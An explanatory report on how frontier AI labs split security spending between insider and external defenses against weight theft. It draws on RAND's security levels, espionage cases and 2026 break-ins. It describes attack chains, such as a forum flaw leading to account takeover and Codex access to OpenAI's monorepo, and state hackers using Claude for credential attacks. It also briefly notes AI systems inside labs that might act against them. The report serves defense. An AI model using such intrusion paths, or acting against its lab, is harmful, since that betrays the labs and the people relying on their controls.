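# Dividing security investment between insider and external defenses at frontier AI labs

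## What is being divided, and who counts as an insider

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the lab within Google, train AI models at the limit of what current technology can do. They put part of their effort into stopping thieves from copying those models. A thief can reach a model through an insider, someone to whom the lab has given access, or by breaking in remotely over a network. The defenses against these two routes overlap only partly, so a lab that spends more on vetting and monitoring its staff has less left for securing its servers. Dividing the effort is hard mainly because defenders can't say with confidence which route the next thief will take.

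### What the thief wants

Training, a long computation, sets the numbers that make up an AI model, which are called its weights. The lab stores a frontier model's weights in a file that runs to terabytes, and anyone who copies the file can run the model.

RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, focused its study of AI security on the weights because they are the product of the data, algorithmic improvements and computing power that make a model expensive. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival without the weights must pay for all of that again, whereas a thief needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language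 models process. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens from a stolen copy. Both models are old by now, but theft is profitable because running a model costs so much less than making one.

A lab loses more than money when its model is stolen. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group that works on protecting labs against the strongest states, points out that a thief can remove the safety training a lab adds before release. The lab also can't control who uses the model or for what, and it can't recall a copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

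Labs have other secrets worth stealing besides weights. An algorithmic trick may fit in a few lines of code, as Thiergart notes, and an engineer can memorize an architecture. Weights are large files, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file. A limit on outgoing data can therefore do a great deal to prevent the theft of weights, but almost nothing to stop someone from leaving with an idea they remember. A lab that cares mostly about its weights has more technical controls to choose from than a lab that cares mostly about its ideas.

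### Three thieves

The first thief is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied files. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, while he was founding an AI company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. It described the chips, networking cards and software behind Google's AI supercomputers, so Ding took information about the infrastructure for training models but no model weights.

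A jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. A federal judge threw out the espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge did so because prosecutors had not shown Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stood, and Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than twelve months. Whatever his motive, he misused access that his employer had given him, so patching would not have stopped him.

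The second thief is a remote attacker, someone without granted access who breaks in over a network, in this case by exploiting a server. According to RAND's summary, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through software flaws that dated from 2010 to 2012, on machines whose owners had never updated them, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. A thief after model weights could begin the same way, by breaking into one neglected machine and then slowly working toward the systems that hold the weights.

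The third thief logs in under an employee's name, perhaps with a password that he tricked the employee into giving up or that somebody left exposed. The breach at LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, began in a related way. RAND traces it to a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. A compromised account is an account or device that belongs to an insider but is controlled by a remote attacker.

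An attack through a compromised account is hard to assign to either the insider or the external budget, because the intruder is an outsider but the lab's logs record an employee with a valid login. In FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, Gary Barlet, an executive at the security vendor Illumio, writes that such an intruder may at first look like the employee, and that the warning signs come later, when the account connects to unfamiliar systems or works outside its normal pattern. A monitoring team looks for the same signs in a dishonest employee. Rex Booth, the security chief of SailPoint, another vendor, goes further in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, arguing that once someone is using legitimate credentials, it is extremely hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. Both men work for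 firms that sell products for this problem, so their sense of urgency should be treated with some caution. RAND, which sells no such products, reaches a similar view, that reducing insider risk also reduces the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders.

The overlap is only partial, though. Behavior monitoring can catch a stranger who has an employee's password, but a background check on that employee cannot, because she has done nothing wrong. Patching her laptop might have kept the stranger out but would not have slowed Ding at all. A lab that budgets monitoring as "insider" and laptop security as "external" will therefore misjudge how much it spends against each threat, because each measure also gives some protection against the other threat, and how much depends on the attacker.

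For dividing a budget against theft, a narrow definition of an insider works better: someone who misuses access the lab has given them. Official definitions are broader. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counts anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff, and the guidance also lists careless employees as a threat. Carelessness still matters, but mostly because it helps remote attackers get in.

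Even the narrow meaning of "insider" covers some odd cases. CISA describes collusion, in which outsiders recruit an employee to help with theft or espionage. In its October 2026 stock-market filing, as summarized in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns of people who might take a job under a false identity and of employees whom outsiders pressure to share data. These employees all count as insiders because the lab gave them access, even if a foreign intelligence service planned the whole operation. Thiergart would extend the term to AI systems that operate inside a lab's data center and might act against the lab. Controls on those systems come out of the same budget but address a different problem from theft by people.

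### Three resources

Money is the obvious thing to divide. It buys software, guards, special hardware and outside testers.

Skilled security staff are a second resource, and a lab can't quickly get more of them by spending more money. At its middle level of protection and above, RAND calls for security teams with concrete experience of advanced persistent threats, which are patient, well-funded intruders, often working for a state. Few people have that experience. An analyst who spends the week reviewing one researcher's unusual file access can't spend that time on unusual network traffic.

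The third resource is the time researchers lose to controls. Getting a second approval for a sensitive action takes minutes or hours, and a locked-down interface to the weights rules out some experiments. RAND found that its experts disagreed most about the measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

These three do not convert neatly into one another. Requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights costs little money but takes a good deal of patience. Hiring an elite outside team to attack the lab's network is expensive, but researchers barely notice it. A split that is even in dollars can therefore be very uneven in lost research hours, and any claim that a lab spends "half on insiders" means little unless we know which resource is being measured.

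The three resources go toward three kinds of defense. Insider defenses mainly target people who have been granted access, external defenses mainly target remote attackers, and shared controls make theft harder for both groups.

| Control | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Insider | Checks a person's background before the lab grants access |
| Behavior monitoring | Insider | Flags people who look for data outside their normal work |
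| Investigations | Insider | Follow up a flag or a colleague's report |
| Patching | External | Fixes known software flaws before an intruder uses them |
| Hardening | External | Removes features and connections an intruder could exploit |
| Intrusion detection | External | Watches networks and devices for signs of a break-in |
| Penetration testing | External | Pays friendly hackers to find the gaps first |
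| Access reduction | Shared | Cuts the number of people and systems that can reach the weights |
| Restricted interfaces | Shared | Let staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard |
| Multiparty authorization | Shared | Requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action |
| Egress limit | Shared | Caps or blocks data leaving a protected system |

The middle column records the main aim of each control, and the compromised account shows why "main" is doing some work there.

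### Five levels of protection

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category of attacker each should stop. Each category includes the abilities of the weaker ones. A lab at SL1 can likely stop amateurs and hackers who attack at random. SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate, opportunistic effort. SL3 should stop organized cybercrime groups and insiders, whom RAND puts in the same category. SL4 should stop standard operations by the world's leading state-backed groups, and the top nations can run more than a hundred of these a year. SL5 should stop the few operations that the most capable nations give top priority. RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a catalog of 38 ways to steal weights, and judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5.

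The scale covers insiders only from its third level. RAND leaves them out of the threat model for SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It generally advises labs to finish one level before investing in the next. A lab that follows this advice will therefore buy most of its external defenses before it builds a program against insiders, even if no one there has decided that remote attackers matter more.

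Labs do not publish which security level (SL) they have reached. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few advanced ones starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. This is one informed person's estimate, now more than a year old.

### What labs disclose about their spending

No frontier lab appears to publish how it divides its security spending between defenses against insiders and remote attackers. Labs do disclose lists of security measures and, occasionally, a spending total.

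Anthropic has said more about its security than most labs. In March 2025, it announced several clearance levels for employees, separate permissions for each role, training on insider risk, searches of its offices for surveillance devices, and an in-house security team with expertise in advanced persistent threats (NBC Los Angeles, *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*). The list covers both insider and external threats but includes no spending figures. Two months later, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described a security standard meant to keep both outsiders and insiders from illicitly obtaining Anthropic's model weights.

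The one available number is Anthropic's estimate that this standard would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, working in security or "security-adjacent" jobs. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes a headcount of about 5,300 from the October 2026 filing, which would make 265 to 530 people. That gives an order of magnitude for the whole effort, but the percentage was a forecast, "security-adjacent" could cover a great many jobs, and the estimate doesn't separate the people who watch for intruders from the people who watch colleagues.

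Labs have a decent reason not to publish how they divide their security investment, since the split would help an attacker work out which route the lab guards less. RAND accepts that labs cannot responsibly share some information about their own defenses, but it worries about leaving such choices to one security team when the consequences reach far beyond its company. Because labs keep their splits private, there is no industry average to copy and no record of which splits have worked.

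### The question, and four answers to it

A lab has to decide how much of its limited money, security staff and research time to put into insider defenses, external defenses and shared controls, without knowing which route a thief is more likely to take.

Counting past thefts does not show whether insiders or outsiders are the more likely route. RAND notes that publicly known attacks are a subset of the real ones, that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and that, according to many of the national security experts it interviewed, the vast majority of the top state operations they know of never became public. Asking experts helps only somewhat. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about how feasible ordinary digital attacks are, but their answers about bribery, extortion and planted job candidates varied widely. They agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but this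 does not establish that insiders are the more likely route.

Labs have four options for dividing security investment. The first is to fund defenses against remote attackers first, because far more people can attack a lab over a network than can get a job there. The second is to fund defenses against insiders first, because insiders start out past most of the barriers that stop everyone else. The third is to start with shared controls, which help against both. The fourth is to raise both defenses to the same level, because a capable thief may compare the routes and take the weaker one. The best choice depends largely on whether real attackers do switch routes, and on how much staff each defense requires and how much it slows research and erodes trust.

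## The case for funding defenses against remote attackers first

A lab that puts remote attackers first pays for patching, hardening, intrusion detection and outside testing before it builds up vetting and investigations of its own staff. The argument for this order is that there are many attackers outside the lab who can keep trying, that software can do much of the work of stopping them, and that AI now finds flaws quickly enough to make this work urgent. Someone can accept this argument and still think a dishonest employee would do more damage, because it is about what to fund first.

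### Numbers, retries, automation and speed

Outsiders outnumber a lab's employees, but most of them couldn't break into anything. Joshua Saxe of the firm Abundant Security, quoted by 张 in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, estimates that until last year only a few thousand people were expert enough to find the flaws hidden in the world's software. One frontier lab employs about that many people. Saxe also says AI agents are passing the skill to people with much less training, which makes outsiders' numbers a stronger reason to fund external defenses first. According to the security firm ThreatDown, criminals can buy access to suitable AI accounts on online forums for as little as $800.

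Outsiders can also fail with little consequence. An employee caught copying files loses the job and may go to prison, as Linwei Ding's case showed, but a remote attacker in another country who sets off an alarm can usually come back the next day from a different server. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1 percent chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63 percent. Halving the chance per attempt lowers this only to about 39 percent.

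Real attempts are not independent. A thief who can't get through a well-built barrier gains little by trying it a hundred times, and every failure leaves traces for the lab to find. The formula fits an attacker who tries a hundred different weak points, and AI has reduced the work this takes. In a campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude model against around 30 organizations, collecting usernames and passwords and reusing the ones that worked. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The hackers could tolerate a low success rate because the AI did most of the work, at times making several requests per second.

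The argument from automation is that a lab can write a patch once and install it on every machine, whereas each investigation of an employee takes up an investigator. OpenAI's co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, gives a small example in his security essay *The Defender's Window*. He asked an OpenAI model to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. He also writes that AI now sorts almost all of OpenAI's security alerts before a person looks at them.

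Brockman runs a company that sells these tools, and a static personal website is much simpler than a lab's network. OpenAI itself still needed many people to improve its security infrastructure. In August 2026, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV republished in November. AI can also sort alerts about employees as easily as alerts about intruders, so it helps with monitoring both. External defense benefits more clearly when AI finds and fixes flaws in code, since a model can't test an engineer's loyalty the way it can test a patch.

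Attackers' growing speed is probably the strongest of these arguments in 2026. OpenAI's models went from solving 27 percent of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 to 76 percent that November, according to the company's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. Defenders have not sped up to match. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 the year before, and fully fixed only 26 percent of them. Software flaws are now the most common way into a victim's network, accounting for 31 percent of breaches, compared with 13 percent for stolen credentials.

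These figures come from different populations, so subtracting 10 hours from 43 days does not give a lab's exposure. But they explain why old flaws have become urgent. An expert once needed weeks to find a flaw on a neglected server and turn it into an attack, so the risk was modest. It is much larger now that an AI agent can search every neglected server a company owns.

Verizon's data also suggest that ordinary defenses remain useful. In a study with Anthropic of 793 attackers who had misused Claude, Verizon found that fewer than 2.5 percent of their techniques were rare. Dozens of known tools already existed for most of the techniques, so defenders mostly need to do familiar things faster. The breach data end in November 2025 and the Claude misuse data in February 2026, and Verizon warned that stronger models might soon make this finding outdated.

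Brockman adds a reason to fund external defenses now. OpenAI first gave its strongest hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, but he says models with openly available weights trail the frontier by only a few months. Defenders therefore have a short time to find flaws in their own systems before attackers have similar tools. Vetting insiders has no comparable deadline, so a lab could reasonably put most of its security investment over the next six months into external defense, even if it wanted an even split over five years.

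### Brockman's four-part strategy

Brockman wrote the essay after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI's strategy begins with code. Its models check changes for vulnerabilities and help developers fix them before release. Brockman wants to eliminate some classes of flaw from new code. These measures defend against external attackers, although checking every change might also catch an engineer who deliberately weakened the code.

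OpenAI also uses its models to monitor its infrastructure around the clock. The models sort alerts and increasingly trigger limited automatic responses, while people make the most consequential decisions. Whether this restrains insiders depends on which alerts the models receive. A model that checks only for malware and odd network connections would miss an employee who reads too many files.

The strategy's work on attack paths does more to address insiders. OpenAI's models continuously search for routes an attacker could take through its systems, including flaws, bad configurations and "overly privileged identities", meaning accounts with more access than they need. Removing an account's unnecessary access limits an employee who abuses the account just as much as it limits a hacker who steals it.

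The last part, which Brockman calls fundamentals, includes network isolation, hardening, patching and least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its work requires. OpenAI is also designing systems in which several independent controls must fail at once for a catastrophe to happen. If one of those controls is a second person's approval, a lone insider can't get past it. Brockman doesn't present any of this as protection against staff, and he doesn't mention vetting or investigating employees. But OpenAI listed an insider-risk program among its defenses in December 2025, so the essay describes what the company was adding, and most of that protected against outsiders or against both outsiders and insiders.

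### Two break-ins in 2026

Three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in July 2026, under a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how they did it. They started with OpenAI's community forum, which runs on software from the company Discourse. With help from Claude, they found a flaw in how the forum handled uploaded images and used it to run their own code on the forum's server. A separate mistake in OpenAI's login system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum.

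One account belonged to an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex, the company's coding agent, to its private code. The researchers used that account to reach OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. Less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw, they proposed one harmless change there as proof and stopped. About 14 hours after they reported the problem, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part.

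Accounts differ on how much the researchers saw. Plumb reports that they stopped short of reading source code. According to 张's summary, they read files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realized the material might be sensitive. OpenAI said its review found "limited" reading of information about the repository and of code changes. Unnamed people in the same summary say the monorepo holds the algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models fast and efficient, but no weights. OpenAI told Reuters that the monorepo contains neither the weights nor critical details of the models. These descriptions agree that the weights are not there but are hard to reconcile on how sensitive the other contents are, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the milder description.

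The second break-in, at Anthropic, came to light in October. Cathedral Systems, a startup founded by former staff of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software directly and failed. It then used AI agents, which took under 12 hours to find a way in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal Slack messages. Reuters reports Cathedral's claim that staff discussed sensitive details of models in some of those Slack channels.

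Anthropic gives a narrower account, acknowledging access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. According to Inc. Russia, which relays the Washington Post's report, Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious.

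Both cases partly support the argument for funding external defenses first. Small teams of outsiders got into the internal systems of two leading labs within days, with AI doing much of the work. A well-funded state could presumably do the same and wouldn't report it. But neither team reached the weights, although the public evidence for that comes largely from the labs. Breaking into a chat service or a code repository is also much easier than copying terabytes out of a protected system.

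In both cases the attackers entered through another company's software. A lab that patched only its own servers would still have been exposed, so a budget for external defense has to include checking vendors and limiting what their products can reach. Verizon found that third parties played some part in 48 percent of breaches, up 60 percent from the previous year. OpenAI responded by hiring one of the intruders, Cathedral, and announced in November 2026 that Cathedral's researchers would work alongside its own teams, using its models to attack its defenses.

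### What the breach statistics can support

Advocates of external defense can also cite Verizon's 2026 report, in which outsiders were behind 88 percent of more than 22,000 breaches. Insiders appeared in 12 percent, down from 18 percent a year earlier. The 12 percent overstates deliberate betrayal because it includes honest mistakes. Privilege misuse, in which people abuse their access, made up only 3 percent of breaches.

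These numbers are weak evidence about the theft of model weights. Most of the outsiders were organized criminals after money, and 48 percent of breaches involved ransomware. Ransomware works on any firm that needs its files back, so criminals can choose whichever victim is easiest to break into. A thief who wants a frontier model's weights must find a way into one of a handful of victims. State-affiliated groups, which have more reason to want the weights, were involved in close to 15 percent of breaches. The share of breaches involving insiders also varies widely by industry. It was 5 percent in manufacturing and 22 percent in education, and the table has no row for AI labs.

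The count also misses undiscovered breaches, whether by insiders or outsiders, so the true ratio could be higher or lower. More importantly, a share of past breaches doesn't measure the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Outsiders could cause 88 percent of breaches by making a vast number of attempts, most of which a well-patched lab would stop. To decide where to spend its next dollar, a lab needs to know how much theft that dollar would prevent on each side, which Verizon's figures don't measure.

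### Anthropic's deferral of the hardest insiders

Anthropic made a choice of this kind in 2025, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protection its models need. The revision came shortly before Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May. The standard still had to stop most employees from stealing weights, but it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, roughly those who already have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. It also did not have to stop states that target Anthropic specifically, on the grounds that a model at this level should add little to what they can already do. Anthropic left stronger protection against insiders working for a state to the next safety level.

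Anthropic deferred defenses against the most capable opponents on both routes, rather than simply ranking hackers above staff. This is a reasonable way to stage the work if the model really is of little use to those opponents, but it affected the two routes unevenly. A state attacking from outside still has to get past everything the lab built to stop criminals, whereas an engineer who works on systems that handle the weights is already past most of those barriers. The deferral therefore removed the main promise of protection against that engineer.

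By February 2026 Anthropic had added controls that slow down both employees and intruders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a risk report from that month in which Anthropic describes allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how quickly data can leave its network. Anthropic could adopt these measures without deciding which of its staff to distrust. The essay still puts the labs' security at roughly RAND's SL3 and describes a gap between Anthropic's current protection and the goals in its 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap.

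### Stolen accounts and granted access

Once Hacktron's researchers had taken over the employee's account, OpenAI's systems treated them as that employee. Patching could no longer help, and the possible damage depended on how much the employee could read. GitHub, which hosts the monorepo, lets a company restrict an account to certain repositories, but Plumb points out that it can't restrict read access to individual folders within a repository. Mandatory reviews can stop someone from changing the code but not from reading it. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. A dishonest engineer with the same access could have read the same code without hacking anything.

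Spending to limit Hacktron's access would therefore have paid for a control that protects against both insiders and remote attackers. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access rules, which is the right kind of precaution against both threats. Supporters of external-first spending can correctly reply that the stolen account began with a software flaw, and that fixing it would have prevented the rest of this attack. But relying on such fixes as a general policy is unlikely to work, because repeated attempts make it likely that one will succeed. The lab would have to close every such path before someone finds it, including those in software it doesn't control.

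The reply also doesn't apply to people who already have access. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has convicted him. If the accusation is true, he relied on access that OpenAI had given him, and faster patching would not have stopped him.

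In April, a group of unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor, on the same day it released the model to a limited set of users. Funding external defense alone does nothing to secure this kind of access, and if thieves compare routes, it also gives them more reason to look for an employee or a contractor.

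## The case for funding defenses against insiders first

A lab that puts insiders first funds vetting, monitoring and investigating its own people before it funds further hardening or outside testing, though it still patches its servers. Supporters of this order claim only that the next dollar reduces risk more if it is spent on insider defenses. Their argument requires that insiders start close to the model weights, that labs have neglected insider defenses, that fast hiring and open research cultures have increased the risk from insiders, and that foreign states can recruit or place people in the labs.

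### Why the next dollar might do more on the inside

An employee starts inside the perimeter, the outer layer of logins, firewalls and patched servers that keeps strangers out. Suppose a remote attacker must get through four barriers to reach the weights and has a 30 percent chance at each, or about 0.8 percent overall. An engineer who faces only the last barrier has a 30 percent chance, about 37 times as high. These numbers are invented, and real barriers are not independent, but they illustrate the disagreement between the two camps, which is about whether outsiders make enough attempts to offset the insider's advantage. In this example, outsiders are the bigger problem if they make more than 37 serious attempts for every one by an insider, and nobody has a good estimate of the real ratio.

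The claim that labs have neglected insiders rests mostly on the order in which they build defenses. RAND's scale doesn't cover insiders until SL3, and Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were still finishing SL2. If he was right, most labs had barely begun defending against insiders when their models were already worth stealing. Anthropic postponed its defenses against sophisticated insiders that spring. The press reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut staff who worked on insider risk. Such cuts could mean less protection, or only that another team took over the work. OpenAI did list an insider-risk program among its defenses that December, and a spokesperson has since told Reuters that it invests heavily in defending against insiders, cybercriminals and states.

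For companies in general, a 2025 Ponemon Institute survey put insider risk at 16.5 percent of IT security budgets, up from 8.2 percent in 2023. DTEX, which sponsored the survey, sells insider-risk software and gains when companies think they should spend more. The survey also covered organizations that had already suffered an insider incident and counted careless mistakes along with theft, so the figure is a poor benchmark for a lab worried about its weights.

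The better argument that insider defenses are underfunded is diminishing returns. A lab that has already paid for ten penetration tests learns less from an eleventh than it would from its first trained investigator. A small share of the security budget doesn't prove underfunding, because a lab with few dishonest employees should spend little on catching them.

Labs have also hired fast. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had about 5,300 employees by October 2026, an average increase of roughly a thousand people a year, and it is hard to know that many new colleagues well. OpenAI has hired hundreds of people from Apple alone, according to The Business Times' *Apple alleges 481 secrets stolen by OpenAI are ‘tip’ of iceberg*.

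These people join companies where a lot of information is easy to access. In the Reuters investigation that NDTV republished, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. AI research grew out of universities, and labs use its open culture to attract researchers and help them come up with ideas. That openness also creates a risk that some employees saw early. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

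AI has made this openness more dangerous. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now sift through it. Supporters of external defense point out that AI helps hackers find flaws, but it also helps a dishonest employee find the few valuable files among the millions he is allowed to read.

### What a state can do

Charges against two Twitter employees show how a government can use a technology company's own staff. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Saudi officials had obtained private information about critics of the kingdom through Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, and Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships. The San Francisco Examiner's *Two former Twitter employees, Saudi businessman accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports allegations that Alzabarah got into more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015 and that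 Abouammo received more than $300,000. Alzabarah fled to Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, and a court has since sentenced him.

The alleged payments are tiny next to the cost of training a frontier model, so a state could afford to try the same thing at an AI lab. Finding a willing person with the right access is harder. Alzabarah worked at a company where an engineer could look up thousands of users, while a well-run lab gives far fewer people access to its weights.

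RAND's 2024 study remains the best expert evidence on insiders. Its 32 interviewees largely agreed that the danger was real but not on how it would arise. A lab needs to know how it would arise before it can choose between better background checks and better monitoring. The sample is also small, and experts in the same field may share blind spots.

The interviews also took place before small teams with AI agents broke into OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal systems within days. The danger from outside has grown since then. Today the same experts might hold the same view of insiders but consider outsiders the greater threat.

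### The Alfozan charges and the Ding conviction

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, joined the company in July 2025. He had previously worked at Meta, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. Prosecutors allege that he asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of executives, and that in late September 2026 someone used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask about building, hiding and remotely listening to a recorder. According to the FBI's account in the Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*, OpenAI staff found a recorder on about September 30 in a USB port behind a television, hidden in toilet paper and holding encrypted data.

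OpenAI examined the device, used it to identify the employee it believed responsible and went to the FBI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room several times, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Prosecutors say that on October 5 he went back into the room and looked behind the television, and that security staff found a second recorder that day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Agents arrested him on October 9. Nothing in the published allegations suggests that his questions to the internal tool set off an alarm when he typed them. Investigators used the questions afterwards to build the case.

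Prosecutors later said they found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) adds that he allegedly uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox, made AI transcripts of them and had photographs of a partnership document marked "confidential". OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

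The government's case is narrower than the headlines suggest. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced only one kind of charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture, Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. But authorities have not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government or that Saudi Arabia directed him, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work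 as a foreign agent, though they do say they found trade-secret material on his computer.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. On November 24 Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The government filed a motion the next day to return him to custody, and a judge was due to hear it on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The court has set his trial for January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to ask for a delay.

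Linwei Ding's case is firmer because a jury convicted him in January 2026 and the trade-secret counts still stand. He began uploading Google's files in May 2022, and agents arrested him 22 months later, in March 2024. The US Department of Justice said at the time that he had secretly affiliated himself with Chinese AI companies. A lab that took that long to notice someone had stolen a copy of its weights would have no way to get it back.

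Neither case is a known theft of weights. Ding took technical documents, and Alfozan allegedly wanted to hear what executives were saying. The cases show that AI companies have had employees who misused their access, which is enough to justify an insider program of some size. They are poor evidence of how often employees would try to take weights.

### What an insider program does

A program begins with vetting, in which the lab checks a candidate's identity, work history, references and criminal record before granting access. For sensitive jobs, it may also ask about foreign contacts and debts. Software can search the records, but a person has to interview the candidate and decide what an odd gap in employment or a large loan means. Vetting is best at catching people who lie about who they are. It is weaker against someone with a strong, genuine record who turns later, or who has always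 intended to steal but has done nothing wrong yet. Alfozan's LinkedIn profile listed MIT and Berkeley, and he had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020. Abouammo was an American citizen, so a lab that closely vetted only foreign nationals would have passed him.

Access reviews come next. Every few months, managers go through a list of what each person can reach and remove whatever the person no longer needs. Software makes the list, but the manager has to know the work well enough to judge what each person needs. Like any cut in access, this is partly a shared control. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter limits of this kind after the bugging charges. Twitter tightened its own rules in December 2015, after Alzabarah had left.

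Behavior monitoring starts once someone has access. Software records how each person normally works and flags departures from that pattern, such as a large download or a search through another team's files. An analyst then reviews each flag and usually finds an innocent reason. AI can do some of this review, but someone still has to ask the employee's manager whether the employee's project recently changed.

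Colleagues notice things that software misses, and a confidential reporting line lets them raise a concern without publicly accusing anyone. According to the indictment, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at an office entrance while he was in China, so the badge records showed him at work when the colleague knew he wasn't. A reporting line needs a trusted person to receive reports and a company that acts on them. Some OpenAI staff who took complaints about security to top leaders and the board came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. People who have had that experience are less likely to report the next problem they see.

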